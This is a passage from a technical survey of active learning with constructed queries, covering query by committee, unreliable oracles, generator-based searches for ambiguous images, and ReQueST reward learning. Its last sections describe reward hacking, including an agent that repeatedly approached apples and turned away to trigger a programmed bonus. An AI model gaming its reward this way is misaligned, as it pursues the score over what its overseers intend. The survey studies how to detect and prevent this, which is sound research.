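A learner that asks only about the first coordinate gains the maximum information from every question, yet its error never falls below 1/6. Alternating between the coordinates would fix this, but information gain gives no reason to alternate because the two midpoints always tie. Alternating isn't always best, either. If 99% of inputs used the first coordinate, asking all ten questions about it would bring the error to about 0.4%, while splitting them evenly would leave it at 1%. The best questions depend on which inputs will occur, and information about the thresholds doesn't include that.

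Eisenberg's thesis, partly joint work with Ronald Rivest, proves a related limit for a learner that doesn't know how often each input occurs. For many common types of rule, including thresholds, letting the learner choose some of its examples cannot significantly reduce the total number it needs to get an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. That number still grows at least in proportion to (1/ε) ln(1/δ).

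The proof uses an adversary that, for any threshold, can find a second one so close that the learner will almost certainly never ask about a point between them. The adversary then picks one point there and makes it account for a fraction ε of all inputs. The two thresholds give that point different labels, so a learner that never sees it will get it wrong under one of them. Only random examples are likely to reveal the point, and *m* of them all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^*m*. For an error of 1% and a failure probability of 5%, the proof requires about 290 examples. If the learner knew that inputs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, seven bisections would be enough.

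This doesn't contradict Baum's result, which concerns computing time. Random examples may contain enough information to determine a network that no known method can find quickly. Eisenberg also shows that partial knowledge of the distribution can make constructed questions useful again. If the learner knows a limit on how much probability a small region can hold, the number of examples needed to learn a rule that divides a space with a flat boundary grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

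### Filtering a stream of real inputs

Another response is to use real inputs instead of constructing them. In many applications, unlabelled inputs are easy to collect but labelling them takes much more work. A minute of recorded speech, for example, can take ten minutes to transcribe word by word. In *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) therefore draw inputs at random from the real source and request labels only for those whose labels can't be determined from the examples already labelled. They call this selective sampling.

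Cohn and colleagues first tried using a single network's uncertainty as the filter, requesting labels where its output was between 0.1 and 0.9. This failed badly in one test, where the positive inputs formed two separate regions and the initial examples happened to miss one of them. The network classified the missed region as negative with high confidence, so after ten rounds of questions it still had not found it. They concluded that the filter should select inputs on which different networks that fit the data disagree.

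Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) introduced query by committee in a paper of the same name. In the two-member version that Freund and colleagues analyse, the learner draws an unlabelled input and picks two rules at random from all those that fit the labels so far. If the two rules disagree on the input, the learner requests its label; otherwise it discards the input and draws another. When an input splits the remaining rules into fractions *F* and 1 − *F*, the learner requests its label with probability 2*F*(1 − *F*), which is a half for an even split but only about 2% when *F* is 0.01.

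This removes the trap in the two-threshold game. The two rules disagree about an input on the first coordinate with probability $L_1$/3, and on the second with probability $L_2$/3. If only the first interval had been bisected ten times, the next question would be 1,024 times more likely to concern the second. The learner doesn't need to be told to alternate, and it would ask fewer questions about a coordinate that was rare. Each question gains about 0.84 bits on average, however many thresholds there are, which is a little less than bisection gains.

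The main theorem applies when two conditions hold. The class of rules must have a finite VC dimension *d*, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. Each question must also gain more than some fixed amount *g* on average, in bits, whatever the earlier answers were. Then, with probability greater than 1 − δ, the learner stops with an error below ε after drawing fewer than $m_0$ inputs, where $m_0$ grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, and requesting fewer than $n_0$ labels:

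$$n_0 = \frac{10(d+1)}{g}\,\ln\frac{4m_0}{\delta}$$

The number of labels needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Freund and colleagues explain that the total information in the labels of *m* random inputs grows roughly like *d* log *m*, because later labels become increasingly predictable, while each question the learner asks adds at least *g*. The questions are a subset of the inputs, so they cannot provide more information in total, and the gaps between them must lengthen exponentially. A long gap means that two randomly chosen rules rarely disagree. The theorem assumes that the true rule is also drawn at random from the same set, so this means that the learner rarely errs.

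The guarantee is loose. For a single threshold, with *g* = 0.84 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula allows about 490 labels for an error of 1% and about 610 for an error of 0.01%. At 0.84 bits per question, about 6 and 14 labels would be typical. Eisenberg's lower bound for learning without such a filter is about 290 and 29,000 labels, so the theorem guarantees fewer labels only when the required error is small. Filtering avoids the adversary because the learner draws enough unlabelled inputs to notice any point that occurs often.

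The theorem also assumes that answers contain no errors and that the true rule is one of the candidates. A stream of digits that people wrote includes some that could be a 5 or a 7. A committee is likely to disagree about those too, and people will still label them inconsistently. Like a pool, the stream may also lack the most informative inputs.

### Accepting "I don't know"

Angluin and colleagues keep the constructed questions but change which answers the oracle may give. In their limited membership query, the oracle either answers correctly or says "I don't know". In a malicious membership query, it may give a wrong answer without warning. An adversary chooses the affected inputs, and the oracle always gives the same reply to the same question, so the learner cannot correct errors by asking again. The final rule may label the "I don't know" inputs either way. They reason that if a person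 can't classify the blur between a 5 and a 7, it doesn't matter what the program calls it.

They give polynomial-time methods for learning monotone DNF formulas from either kind of oracle. These formulas are rules such as "(*a* and *b*) or *c*" that never use "not". The learner must also be able to make equivalence queries, which always receive correct answers. The time allowed depends on *L*, a limit on the total size of the list of affected inputs, which is unrelated to the interval lengths above. A short list is plausible for strings with a few exceptions, but much less so for pictures, because an enormous number of images lie between a 5 and a 7.

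Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1997), in *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries*, limit where the oracle can fail instead of how often. Answers near the boundary may be wrong or "don't care", and the paper's model excludes naturally occurring inputs from this region. Under these conditions, they extend an algorithm of Baum's to learn the region where two half-spaces overlap, despite wrong answers near its edges. The assumption about natural inputs fits the averaged images, which nobody would write, but not a carelessly written digit that could be either of two digits.

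### Putting the question to a laboratory

Constructed questions work better when an experiment can supply the answer. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) describes a system that investigated which genes yeast uses to make certain amino acids. Each question paired a yeast strain lacking a particular gene with a mixture of nutrients, and the label was whether the yeast grew. Settles classifies these experiments as membership queries. Unlike a picture halfway between two digits, an untried combination of strain and nutrients still gives an observable result. The available strains and chemicals also limit the search to experiments that the laboratory can carry out.

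The system began with a logical model of the yeast's chemistry and a set of hypotheses about which gene produces which enzyme. According to *Using a logical model to predict the growth of yeast*, it selected the experiment most likely to refute the largest number of hypotheses, while also trying to keep the total cost low. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* reports that the robot ran the experiment, recorded the result and updated the hypotheses without human help, apart from maintenance and supplies. Choosing experiments this way cost a third as much as always running the cheapest one, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. The system also performed competitively with people choosing the experiments.

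A laboratory can also answer far more questions than a person. *Representation of research hypotheses* reports that the robot, called Adam, could start about 1,000 new experiments a day. In *The automation of science*, King, Rowland and colleagues (2009) describe how Adam went on to generate and test its own hypotheses about yeast genes. They confirmed its conclusions with manual experiments.

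## Image generators as the search space: ambiguous pictures for classifiers

Averaging the pixels of a 5 and a 7 gives an image that nobody would write, so a search through pixels soon reaches images that people can't label. An image generator is a neural network *G* that turns a list of numbers *z*, called the latent vector, into an image *G*(*z*). It is trained on real images, so its outputs resemble them. Searching over *z* instead of pixels limits the search to images the generator can produce, so nobody has to define "natural".

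Most of this work uses either a variational autoencoder (VAE) or a generative adversarial network (GAN). A VAE has an encoder, which compresses an image into a latent vector, and a decoder, which reconstructs the image from that vector. Training reduces the reconstruction error while pushing the latent vectors towards a standard normal distribution, so a random vector from that distribution should decode to a plausible image. A GAN trains its generator against a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. GAN images are usually sharper than VAE images, but the generator may reproduce only part of the variety in the real images, a failure called mode collapse.

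If latent vectors follow a standard normal distribution, the logarithm of their density is −‖*z*‖²/2 plus a constant. The general objective becomes

$$\max_z\; U(G(z)) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2$$

so the realism term is a penalty on long latent vectors. Many methods set λ to zero and rely on the generator alone.

### Labelling images near the boundary

Zhu and Bento (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Active Learning*, returned to the task on which Lang and Baum had failed, telling a 5 from a 7. Their method, GAAL, works as follows:

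1. Train a GAN on all the unlabelled images.
2. Label a few random images and train a classifier on them.
3. Search for latent vectors whose images lie closest to the classifier's boundary.
4. Ask a person to label those images, retrain the classifier on the enlarged set, and return to step 3 until the labelling budget runs out.

The search in step 3 solves

$$\min_z\; \lvert W\cdot\varphi(G(z)) + b\rvert$$

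where φ turns an image into a list of features, *W* holds their weights and *b* is a number. The expression inside the bars is zero on the boundary. The classifier is linear, but the generator makes the problem non-convex, so Zhu and Bento used gradient descent with periodic restarts and accepted good local solutions.

GAAL started with 50 labelled images and added 10 per round. In one test, the training images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the test images came from another collection, USPS. Training the same classifier on all of the roughly 11,000 MNIST images of a 5 or a 7 gave 70.44% accuracy on USPS. With 350 labels, GAAL beat both that result and a pool method that picks the existing images closest to the classifier's decision boundary. In a separate comparison, GAAL reached 76.42% with 250 labels, against 67.87% for 250 randomly chosen images.

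GAAL lost its advantage when the test images also came from MNIST, and its accuracy began to fall after about 100 labels. Zhu and Bento suggest that the boundary hardly moved between rounds, so the search kept producing similar images close to it until they dominated the training set. A pool has a limited number of images near the boundary, so a pool method eventually has to choose images farther away, but a generator can keep producing images near it. On USPS, adding one round of random selection after every five rounds of GAAL worked better than either method alone.

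With colour photographs, people could still label only the subjects that the generator drew recognisably. They could not confidently identify most of the generated cats and dogs, so Zhu and Bento switched to cars and horses and told the labellers to skip any image they could not make out.

An input can also be near the decision boundary whatever the cause of the model's uncertainty. This matters more when searching inside a generator, as Smith and Gal (2018) show in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*. For 3,000 random pairs of digits from different classes, they compared the average of the two images' pixels with the image decoded from the average of their latent vectors. Predictive entropy was high for both. Disagreement between repeated runs of one network with random units switched off was high for the pixel averages but not for the decoded images,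 which looked like ambiguous digits. A search for high entropy in latent space may therefore find mostly aleatoric uncertainty.

### Marking where the class changes

In *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models*, Huijser and van Gemert (2017) pick an image the classifier is uncertain about, draw a line through its latent vector perpendicular to the classifier's current boundary, and decode evenly spaced points along the line. A person sees the resulting row of images, in which, say, a 0 gradually turns into an 8, and marks where the change happens. This resembles Baum and Lang's bisection, except that the person marks the change once instead of answering a series of questions. They then retrain the classifier to fit its boundary both to the labelled images and through the marked points.

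A classifier trained on all the labels stood in for the person. Marking the boundary worked better than labelling single images on all three datasets, with each of four ways of choosing the starting image. When the starting image was the most uncertain one, marking the boundary raised average accuracy over 150 questions from 96.0% to 97.2% for handwritten 0s and 8s, and from 79.1% to 82.9% for the same digits in photographs of house numbers.

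Real annotators produced weaker results. Ten people marked ten rows from each dataset, and 8 of the 30 rows showed no change of class, including half of those meant to turn shoes into bags. On MNIST, people's marks differed from the average by about four images, which is roughly the level of random error at which the advantage over ordinary labelling disappeared in a simulation. When a person answered the first ten questions, the improvement was statistically significant only on MNIST.

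### Sampling images with a chosen prediction

Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *BAYES-TREX*, wanted to show developers how a classifier behaves, so they looked for a varied sample of images instead of a single best one. The user states a data distribution *p(x)* and a target prediction *q*, such as equal confidence in two classes. The method then aims to sample from the posterior distribution

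$$p(x \mid f(x)=q)\;\propto\; p(x)\,p(f(x)=q \mid x)$$

where *f(x)* is the classifier's prediction. Images that match *q* exactly are so rare that a sampler would almost never land on one. Booth and colleagues therefore accept near misses, with a tolerance σ, and run the search in latent space:

$$p(z \mid u=q)\;\propto\; p(z)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert f(G(z))-q\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here *u* is a noisy copy of the prediction. Taking logarithms and multiplying by 2σ² gives the general objective again, with closeness to the target as the score and λ = 2σ². Booth and colleagues set σ to 0.05, so λ is 0.005. With two labels and a 50/50 target, an image that the classifier rates 60/40 gets about 1/55 of the weight of an equally probable image rated 50/50. To find images that are ambiguous between two of many labels, they used a simpler variant that compares only the leading probabilities.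 Drawing 2,000 digits by Markov chain sampling took about 40 minutes on one graphics card.

Booth and colleagues found only 12 images in the 10,000-image MNIST test set for which the classifier gave two digits a probability between 40% and 60% each. These covered 10 of the 45 possible pairs. With a VAE as the data distribution, their method found ambiguous images for 38 pairs. It failed for some dissimilar pairs, such as 0 and 7.

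The sampler rarely found ambiguous images when it used a GAN. Either it could not move around the GAN's latent space, or the classifier was rarely uncertain about sharp images. To find out which, Booth and colleagues trained another classifier to split its prediction evenly between each digit and the next one up. The sampler then found ambiguous images for all ten pairs with the same GAN, so it could move around the latent space. Some of the ambiguity found with the VAE may therefore come from its blurry images.

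One experiment in an earlier version, *Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks* (Booth, Shah and colleagues, 2020), uses no learned generator. It makes "houses" and "rockets" by drawing a triangle on top of a rectangle, with sizes taken from known distributions, so "natural" has an exact definition. The search found many more ambiguous shapes than random sampling did.

The stated distribution need not match the classifier's training data, and changing it reveals different faults. If the user leaves out one class, every image that the classifier confidently assigns to that class is an error. Searching computer-rendered scenes without spheres turned up one in which a classifier detected a sphere with 97.1% confidence. Deleting a small red cylinder reduced that confidence to 0.1%. Ordinary test sets are a poor source of such errors. Of the 84 MNIST test images for which a classifier's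 high-confidence prediction differed from the label, 60 were mislabelled.

Booth and colleagues also compared two classifiers trained on house numbers, one of which had been adapted to handwriting using unlabelled MNIST images. The adapted classifier was more accurate on MNIST overall (71% against 61%), but less accurate on generated images that it classified with high confidence (72% against 80%). They labelled only 100 such images per classifier, so the second difference could be due to chance. The pattern of errors is more informative, because the adapted classifier was wrong about all ten images that it confidently classified as a 1.

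### Digits that are ambiguous in themselves

A classifier can be uncertain about a clear digit. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call an image truly ambiguous only if more than one label has a non-zero probability of being correct, whatever any model predicts. They inspected the 300 MNIST test images with the highest predictive entropy and found 18 that looked possibly ambiguous to them.

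AmbiGuess generates ambiguous images without using the classifier under test. It trains a separate autoencoder for each pair of classes, because the path from 0 to 7 in an ordinary latent space may pass through the 4s. Training pushes the two classes into separate clusters, for example around (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and points in the gap between them decode to mixtures of the two digits. A discriminator estimates how strongly each point belongs to each class. AmbiGuess uses these estimates as the image's probabilistic label and discards points where one class clearly dominates. To vary the images, it samples more often where a small step in latent space changes the image a lot.

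Networks trained on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous digits ranked the two intended classes highest for 95% of the ambiguous test images. Networks trained only on ordinary digits did this for 32%, so many of the images were unfamiliar to them as well as ambiguous. Weiss and colleagues inspected 300 images per dataset themselves and found few bad digits, but they did not test the images on independent people. Many of the clothing images showed impossible mixtures, such as a shoe overlaid on a bag.

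They used the images to test 16 misprediction detectors, programs that flag inputs a classifier is likely to get wrong. The table shows results for four of the detectors. Each entry is the chance that a detector scores a problem image higher than an ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The left number is for MNIST and the right is for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

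| Detector | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy of one network | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.74 |
| Disagreement among 20 networks | 0.84 / 0.57 | not tested | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.88 / 0.70 |
| Distance from the network's responses to training images | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
| Autoencoder's reconstruction error | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.49 |

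Corrupted images had damage such as noise, and invalid ones were clothes shown to a digit classifier or digits shown to a clothing classifier. The images in the last three columns are outside the training distribution, but the ambiguous ones are not, because Weiss and colleagues put similar images in the training set.

That design explains much of the result. Entropy is high when an image lies between two classes. But a network can respond to an unfamiliar image much as it does to a familiar one, and a strong adversarial attack can make it confident in the wrong answer, so entropy misses many of these cases. Distance from the training images measures unfamiliarity, and the ambiguous digits were familiar. Its scores on those digits fall well below 0.5, so by this measure they were more typical than ordinary digits. The autoencoder scored 0.49 because an autoencoder that can reconstruct detailed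 clothing can reconstruct simple digits too. Weiss and colleagues conclude that developers need several kinds of detector.

For active learning, they recommend giving truly ambiguous images the lowest priority or leaving them out. GAAL's search has no way to do this.

### What a generator omits and what it lets in

A generator can only produce the kinds of images it has learned, and mode collapse can make it miss even cases that are in its training data. In their 2020 experiments, Booth, Shah and colleagues sampled ambiguous digits from a GAN and got fewer than ten distinct results, though the classifier's confidence on sharp images may have contributed as much as the GAN did.

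A generator can also produce images that resemble nothing in its training data. Smith and Gal mapped a classifier's uncertainty across the two-dimensional latent space of a VAE and found "holes", regions that decoded to nonsense but that the classifier labelled confidently. It classified one shapeless image as a 2. Predictive entropy is low in a hole, and disagreement can never exceed predictive entropy, so a search for high values of either score will move away from it. The search therefore misses the regions where the classifier is most overconfident. Combining several separately trained networks removed some of the holes.

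Images near a classifier's decision boundary are often less realistic than the generator's other output. In *Finding Patterns in Ambiguity*, Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues trained GANs to produce images that would confuse particular classifiers, then kept only those very close to the boundary. This filtering removed an average of 86% of the images and raised the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far a set of images differs statistically from real ones, by 250 points. The distance tends to rise as a set gets smaller, so the smaller set may account for part of the increase.

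### How often people reject generated images

Software testers count an image as valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels, which is a weaker requirement than realism. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022), 220 people judged images that five test generators had produced and a classifier had got wrong. One of these tools, Sinvad, searches an image generator's latent space. People accepted all its handwritten digits and 90% of its house numbers as valid, but only 60% of its imitations of ImageNet photographs. These percentages exclude images on which the two assessors disagreed, including half of the ImageNet imitations.

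Riccio and Tonella tried two automatic validators that use a VAE's reconstruction error to decide whether an image belongs to the training distribution. Across all the images, the validators agreed with people 78% of the time, but they accepted every ImageNet image, including incoherent patchworks, because the VAEs had learned enough small-scale features to reconstruct almost anything.

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared VAEs and GANs with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps until an image appears. An evolutionary search altered each latent vector until the classifier's prediction changed, so the images lay just across the decision boundary. The table gives the share of these images that people judged valid when the search took larger steps.

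| Images | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 74% | 70% | 40% |
| House numbers | 39% | 36% | 23% |
| Small colour photographs | 31% | 32% | 62% |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 100% | 84% | 94% |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 80% | 87% | 100% |

The VAE's high figures for ImageNet are based on 14 images of teddy bears and 25 of pizzas, because the classifier recognised few of the VAE's starting images. The diffusion model was a version of Stable Diffusion adapted to each dataset, and Maryam and colleagues suspect that its original training on colour pictures made it worse at greyscale digits.

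A generated image can be valid but no longer belong to its original class. Of the 87 diffusion-generated digits that changed the classifier's answer, people judged 35 valid, and only 12 of those still showed the original digit. The classifier may have been right about the other 23. This makes a test that assumes the original label unreliable, but it matters little in active learning, where a person supplies a new label anyway.

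A tester can trade variety for validity. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, did so by truncation, which pulls each latent vector *w* towards the average vector $\bar w$:

$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w)$$

Truncation at ψ = 1 changes nothing, and smaller values of ψ give more typical images. In searches for digits on a classifier's boundary, reducing ψ from 1 to 0.6 raised the number that people accepted from 11 of 25 to 20 of 25, but one measure of variety among the accepted images fell by about a fifth. At 0.5, the number accepted dropped to 17. For small colour photographs, the share accepted rose from 52% to 68%. Truncation acts much like the realism term and also moves the search away from rare inputs.

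### Diffusion models

Diffusion models produce complex scenes better than older generators, but they are harder to search. The one that Maryam and colleagues used had 16,384 latent dimensions, about 20 times the number of pixels in an MNIST image, and took about a second to generate a digit. Their GAN had 100 latent dimensions and took less than a millisecond. Booth and colleagues' sampler works only in low-dimensional latent spaces.

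Recent work uses diffusion models. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes a search for images of digits that lie on the decision boundaries of neural networks. Images from earlier methods were often unrecognisable, and people classified them almost at random. Adding a diffusion model trained on MNIST made the images look more like real handwriting and gave them more influence on what people saw. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) covers photographs, faces and road scenes. For road scenes, the generator follows a map that labels the kind of object in each part of the picture, so the tester can control the layout.

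*RBT4DNN* (2025) uses a diffusion model to generate test images from written requirements instead of searching near a boundary. No precise specification exists for checking whether an image meets its requirement, so the researchers inspected random samples themselves.

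## Learning a reward from imagined behaviour: ReQueST

A constructed question can also be about behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible, where the reward is a number attached to each step. In a game, the reward can be the score, but nobody has a formula for driving well. For tasks like driving, researchers often train a reward model, a network that predicts how a person would rate each step, and have the agent maximise the predicted ratings. Where those predictions are too high, the agent can earn reward for behaviour the person doesn't want, which is called reward hacking.

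The labels for a reward model can leave the same kind of gap as the army's photographs. Reddy and colleagues illustrate this with the trolley problem, in which a train is heading towards people and its driver can divert it onto another track. The two candidate rewards are a consequentialist one, which favours the track with fewer people, and a deontological one, which never favours diverting the train towards anyone.

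| People on the current track | People on the other track | Consequentialist reward | Deontological reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | stay | stay |
| 3 | 0 | divert | divert |
| 1 | 3 | stay | stay |
| 3 | 1 | divert | stay |

If only situations like the first three occur in training, both rewards fit every label, however many a person provides. One label for the fourth situation would distinguish between the rewards, but an agent could run for a very long time without encountering that situation.

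### How the method constructs its questions

ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization", constructs such situations by search. A trajectory τ is a sequence of states and actions, such as 50 frames of a driving game with the steering, accelerator and brake settings at each frame. The method works as follows:

1. Record behaviour in the training environment, without any rewards, and train a generative model on it. One part, the dynamics model, predicts which state follows each action. The model's estimate of how likely a trajectory is has the form $p(\tau) \propto p(s_0)\prod_t p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$.
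2. Search for the trajectory that maximises *J*(τ) + λ log *p*(τ), which is the general objective with *J* as the score. For images, run the search in the latent space of a VAE.
3. Ask a person to label each step good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Retrain an ensemble of four reward networks on all the labels, and return to step 2 until the person is satisfied with the predictions.
5. Deploy an agent that plans its actions using the reward and dynamics models.

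The predicted reward is an average of three fixed rewards, weighted by the ensemble's probabilities for the three labels. In one test, the rewards were 1 for a good step, 0 for a neutral one and −10 for an unsafe one, so a step with a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe had a predicted reward of −0.1.

The best question is the one whose answer would most improve the deployed agent. Calculating that improvement requires averaging over all possible trajectories and knowing where the agent will operate. Reddy and colleagues therefore use four simpler objectives and construct one trajectory for each in every round.

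| Objective | Score *J*(τ) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Disagreement among the reward networks, averaged over the steps | Get labels that are likely to change the predictions |
| High reward | Sum of the predicted rewards | Find reward hacking before an agent does |
| Low reward | The same sum with its sign reversed | Add examples of unsafe states, which ordinary behaviour rarely includes |
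| Novelty | Distance from the trajectories already labelled | Cover more kinds of behaviour, especially early on, when disagreement is unreliable |

The uncertainty score is an average over steps, but log *p*(τ) is a sum, so the same λ penalises a long trajectory more heavily. In a 50-step trajectory, one bit of disagreement at a single step adds only 0.02 bits to the score.

The person can also use the questions to decide when to stop labelling. If the trajectories with the most disagreement are easy to label, the reward model still has something to learn, but if the person finds them ambiguous too, more labels are unlikely to help much.

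### Tests with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on three tasks, with three random seeds each, using a program with access to the right answers in place of a person. The program could label anything the search produced, so the tests avoided the labelling problem that had made Lang and Baum's approach fail with constructed digits.

In the handwritten digit task, the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9, and the test environment only 0 to 4. In the navigation task, an agent moved around a unit square with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. It started at the lower left in training but at the upper right in the test, so it had to get around the trap. Car Racing, a video game seen from above, used the same kind of starting position in training and testing.

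The baselines' queries used behaviour that had occurred in the training environment, where an agent acted either at random or to maximise the current reward model. In the navigation task, the agent could move at most 0.01 per step, so 1,000 random steps would typically take it no more than about 0.3 from its start, and it rarely came near the trap. The baselines' reward models recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents fell into the trap in 75% of test runs and never completed the task. ReQueST's reward model recognised all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap in test runs. ReQueST also avoided the trap during training, because its queries about the trap did not require sending an agent there.

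The high-reward questions exposed an error in the reward model in the same task. From a few demonstrations of moving up and to the right to reach the goal, the model had extrapolated that going further in that direction would earn even more reward. Its first high-reward questions were therefore about the upper right corner, and the simulated user labelled them neutral.

Much of ReQueST's advantage in navigation came from being able to ask about any position. When Reddy and colleagues let a baseline ask about positions chosen at random from anywhere, ReQueST's only advantage was that it learned faster. The same was true against a baseline that sampled digits at random from the generator. In Car Racing, optimising the questions also produced a clearly better agent than generating them with random actions in the learned simulator.

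Removing one objective at a time showed that the uncertainty objective mattered for digits and navigation. In Car Racing, the most complex task, removing the low-reward objective hurt results the most. Cars in that game seldom leave the road unless someone looks for ways to make them.

### How much realism was best

| Task | How the test differed from training | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Entirely different digits | An intermediate value |
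| Navigation | Start in the opposite corner | 0 |
| Car Racing | No deliberate difference | ∞ |

At λ = ∞, every state must be exactly the one the dynamics model predicts from the previous state and action. At λ = 0, the search can place one state after another even if no action leads between them. In navigation, each question was a single step that could take the agent from the start to any position on the map.

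Even a tiny λ would have prevented those questions. The dynamics model gives the next position a normal distribution centred on where the action leads. If the standard deviation were 0.01, a jump to a point one unit away would lower the natural logarithm of *p* by about 4,900. Disagreement over three labels can add at most 1.1, so any λ above about 0.0002 would favour staying near the start. Reddy and colleagues tested only 0 and ∞ on this task, which they describe as a sanity check designed so that 0 should do best and ∞ should fail.

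In Car Racing, the unrestricted search produced incomprehensible trajectories even when λ was high. Reddy and colleagues therefore started each trajectory from a real frame and let the search choose only the actions and how to blend the dynamics model's five predicted next states. Requiring strict feasibility still worked best. The deployed car would drive on roads much like those in training, so labels for impossible driving were of little use.

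The best λ therefore depends on how much the deployment environment will differ from the training environment, and ReQueST has no information about that. Reddy and colleagues compared values of λ by performance in the test environment, which a real user could not do before deployment. The size of the difference also affects whether constructing questions is worthwhile. In the training environment, ReQueST's digit and navigation models did no better than the baselines, and in some cases did worse.

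The digit result depends on the VAE's training data as well as on λ. The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9, but Reddy and colleagues trained the VAE on all ten. They explain in a footnote that this simplified the experiments and allowed ReQueST to construct the digits 0 to 4. A 3 therefore counted as a natural image from the start, although the agent would never encounter one in the training environment. The baseline could use queries only about the digits 5 to 9, while ReQueST's generator had already learned what the test digits look like.

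This may be reasonable in practice, since unlabelled data often covers more situations than an agent's training does. But the test doesn't show that ReQueST can find unfamiliar cases by itself. If the VAE had been trained only on the digits 5 to 9, the realism term would have steered the search away from the test digits, and even with λ set to zero, the VAE might not have been able to generate them.

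### People watching imagined video

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated user with paid contractors. The agent had to collect three apples in a 3D arena, seen from its own viewpoint, without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the dynamics model, and labelling took another 10 hours. The contractors drew a curve under each short video to show how well the agent was doing at every moment, instead of choosing among three labels.

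Rahtz and colleagues collected 500 curves for videos of random actions, then 200 for videos that a search had constructed to have a high or low predicted reward. The search did not use disagreement or novelty. They did not train an agent on the random videos alone, so we can't tell from their results how much the constructed ones contributed.

The resulting agent typically ate two of the three apples. A standard reinforcement learning agent given the true rewards ate all three but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them by contractors exploring the arena. In a second arena, the standard agent was rewarded according to the distance between two movable blocks, and it learned to push them apart instead of collecting apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task there.

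The imagined videos were often blurry. Apples shimmered in and out of view, and long sequences sometimes became a jumble of colours. Contractors were instructed to draw a 0 if they couldn't tell what was happening, so an unreadable frame became a training example with a reward of 0, the same as a clear view with no apple. Angluin and colleagues had instead left the final rule free to label such unclear inputs either way. Rahtz and colleagues attribute many of the reward model's mistakes to the poor video quality.

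The reward model also received only one frame at a time, so it could not detect that an apple had just been eaten. Rahtz and colleagues added a programmed bonus whenever the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped. The agent sometimes triggered this bonus repeatedly by approaching an apple and turning sharply away.

### Other ways to construct the question

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search with a person, who plays a driving game inside the learned simulator for a few minutes and deliberately drives onto the grass or into other cars. The user then compares pairs of clips from these sessions and says whether safety was the reason for each choice. Collecting clips this way took much less computation than constructing them by repeated optimisation, and in some cases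 produced a better agent. The method chooses clips at random, because other ways of selecting them had offered no significant advantage in early trials. But users can only act out mistakes they think of, and Reddy and colleagues designed ReQueST to find behaviour that users may not anticipate.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the behaviour feasible and changes the environment. It samples several rewards that are plausible given the answers so far, works out the best behaviour under each, and shows a person the pair of behaviours that would be most informative to compare. An outer search changes the environment, for example by turning a paved street into a grass one, until the candidate rewards lead to different routes. Tung and colleagues chose this design partly because searching directly for informative pairs often ends at a local maximum.

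They tested CRED by telling 25 people what to prefer and checking the learned rewards against those preferences. After six comparisons about delivery routes, the median correlation with the intended reward was 0.78, against 0.57 when the comparisons used random behaviour in random environments. The random method had done well on the same task with simulated users, but people found its comparisons harder. Their median rating for ease of choosing was 4.5 out of 7, against 6 for CRED's comparisons. Simulations don't capture this difficulty because every comparison is equally easy for a simulated user.

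*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses no dynamics model. Language models propose a few measurable features, such as the strictness of a pandemic lockdown and the share of people in a critical condition, with a likely range for each. An imagined trajectory is a list of feature totals drawn at random from those ranges, and many are physically impossible. Each query uses the pair of trajectories on which the candidate rewards disagree most, chosen from pairs that differ in at most two features.

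With labels computed from the true reward, this method needed about as many comparisons as learning from real trajectories, or fewer. Impossible combinations of features can be informative because the learned reward is a weighted sum of the features, so any comparison narrows the possible weights. Drawing random values for the environment's raw measurements worked much worse, which suggests that the choice of features matters a lot. Programs supplied all the labels, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason meaningfully about trajectories that could never happen.

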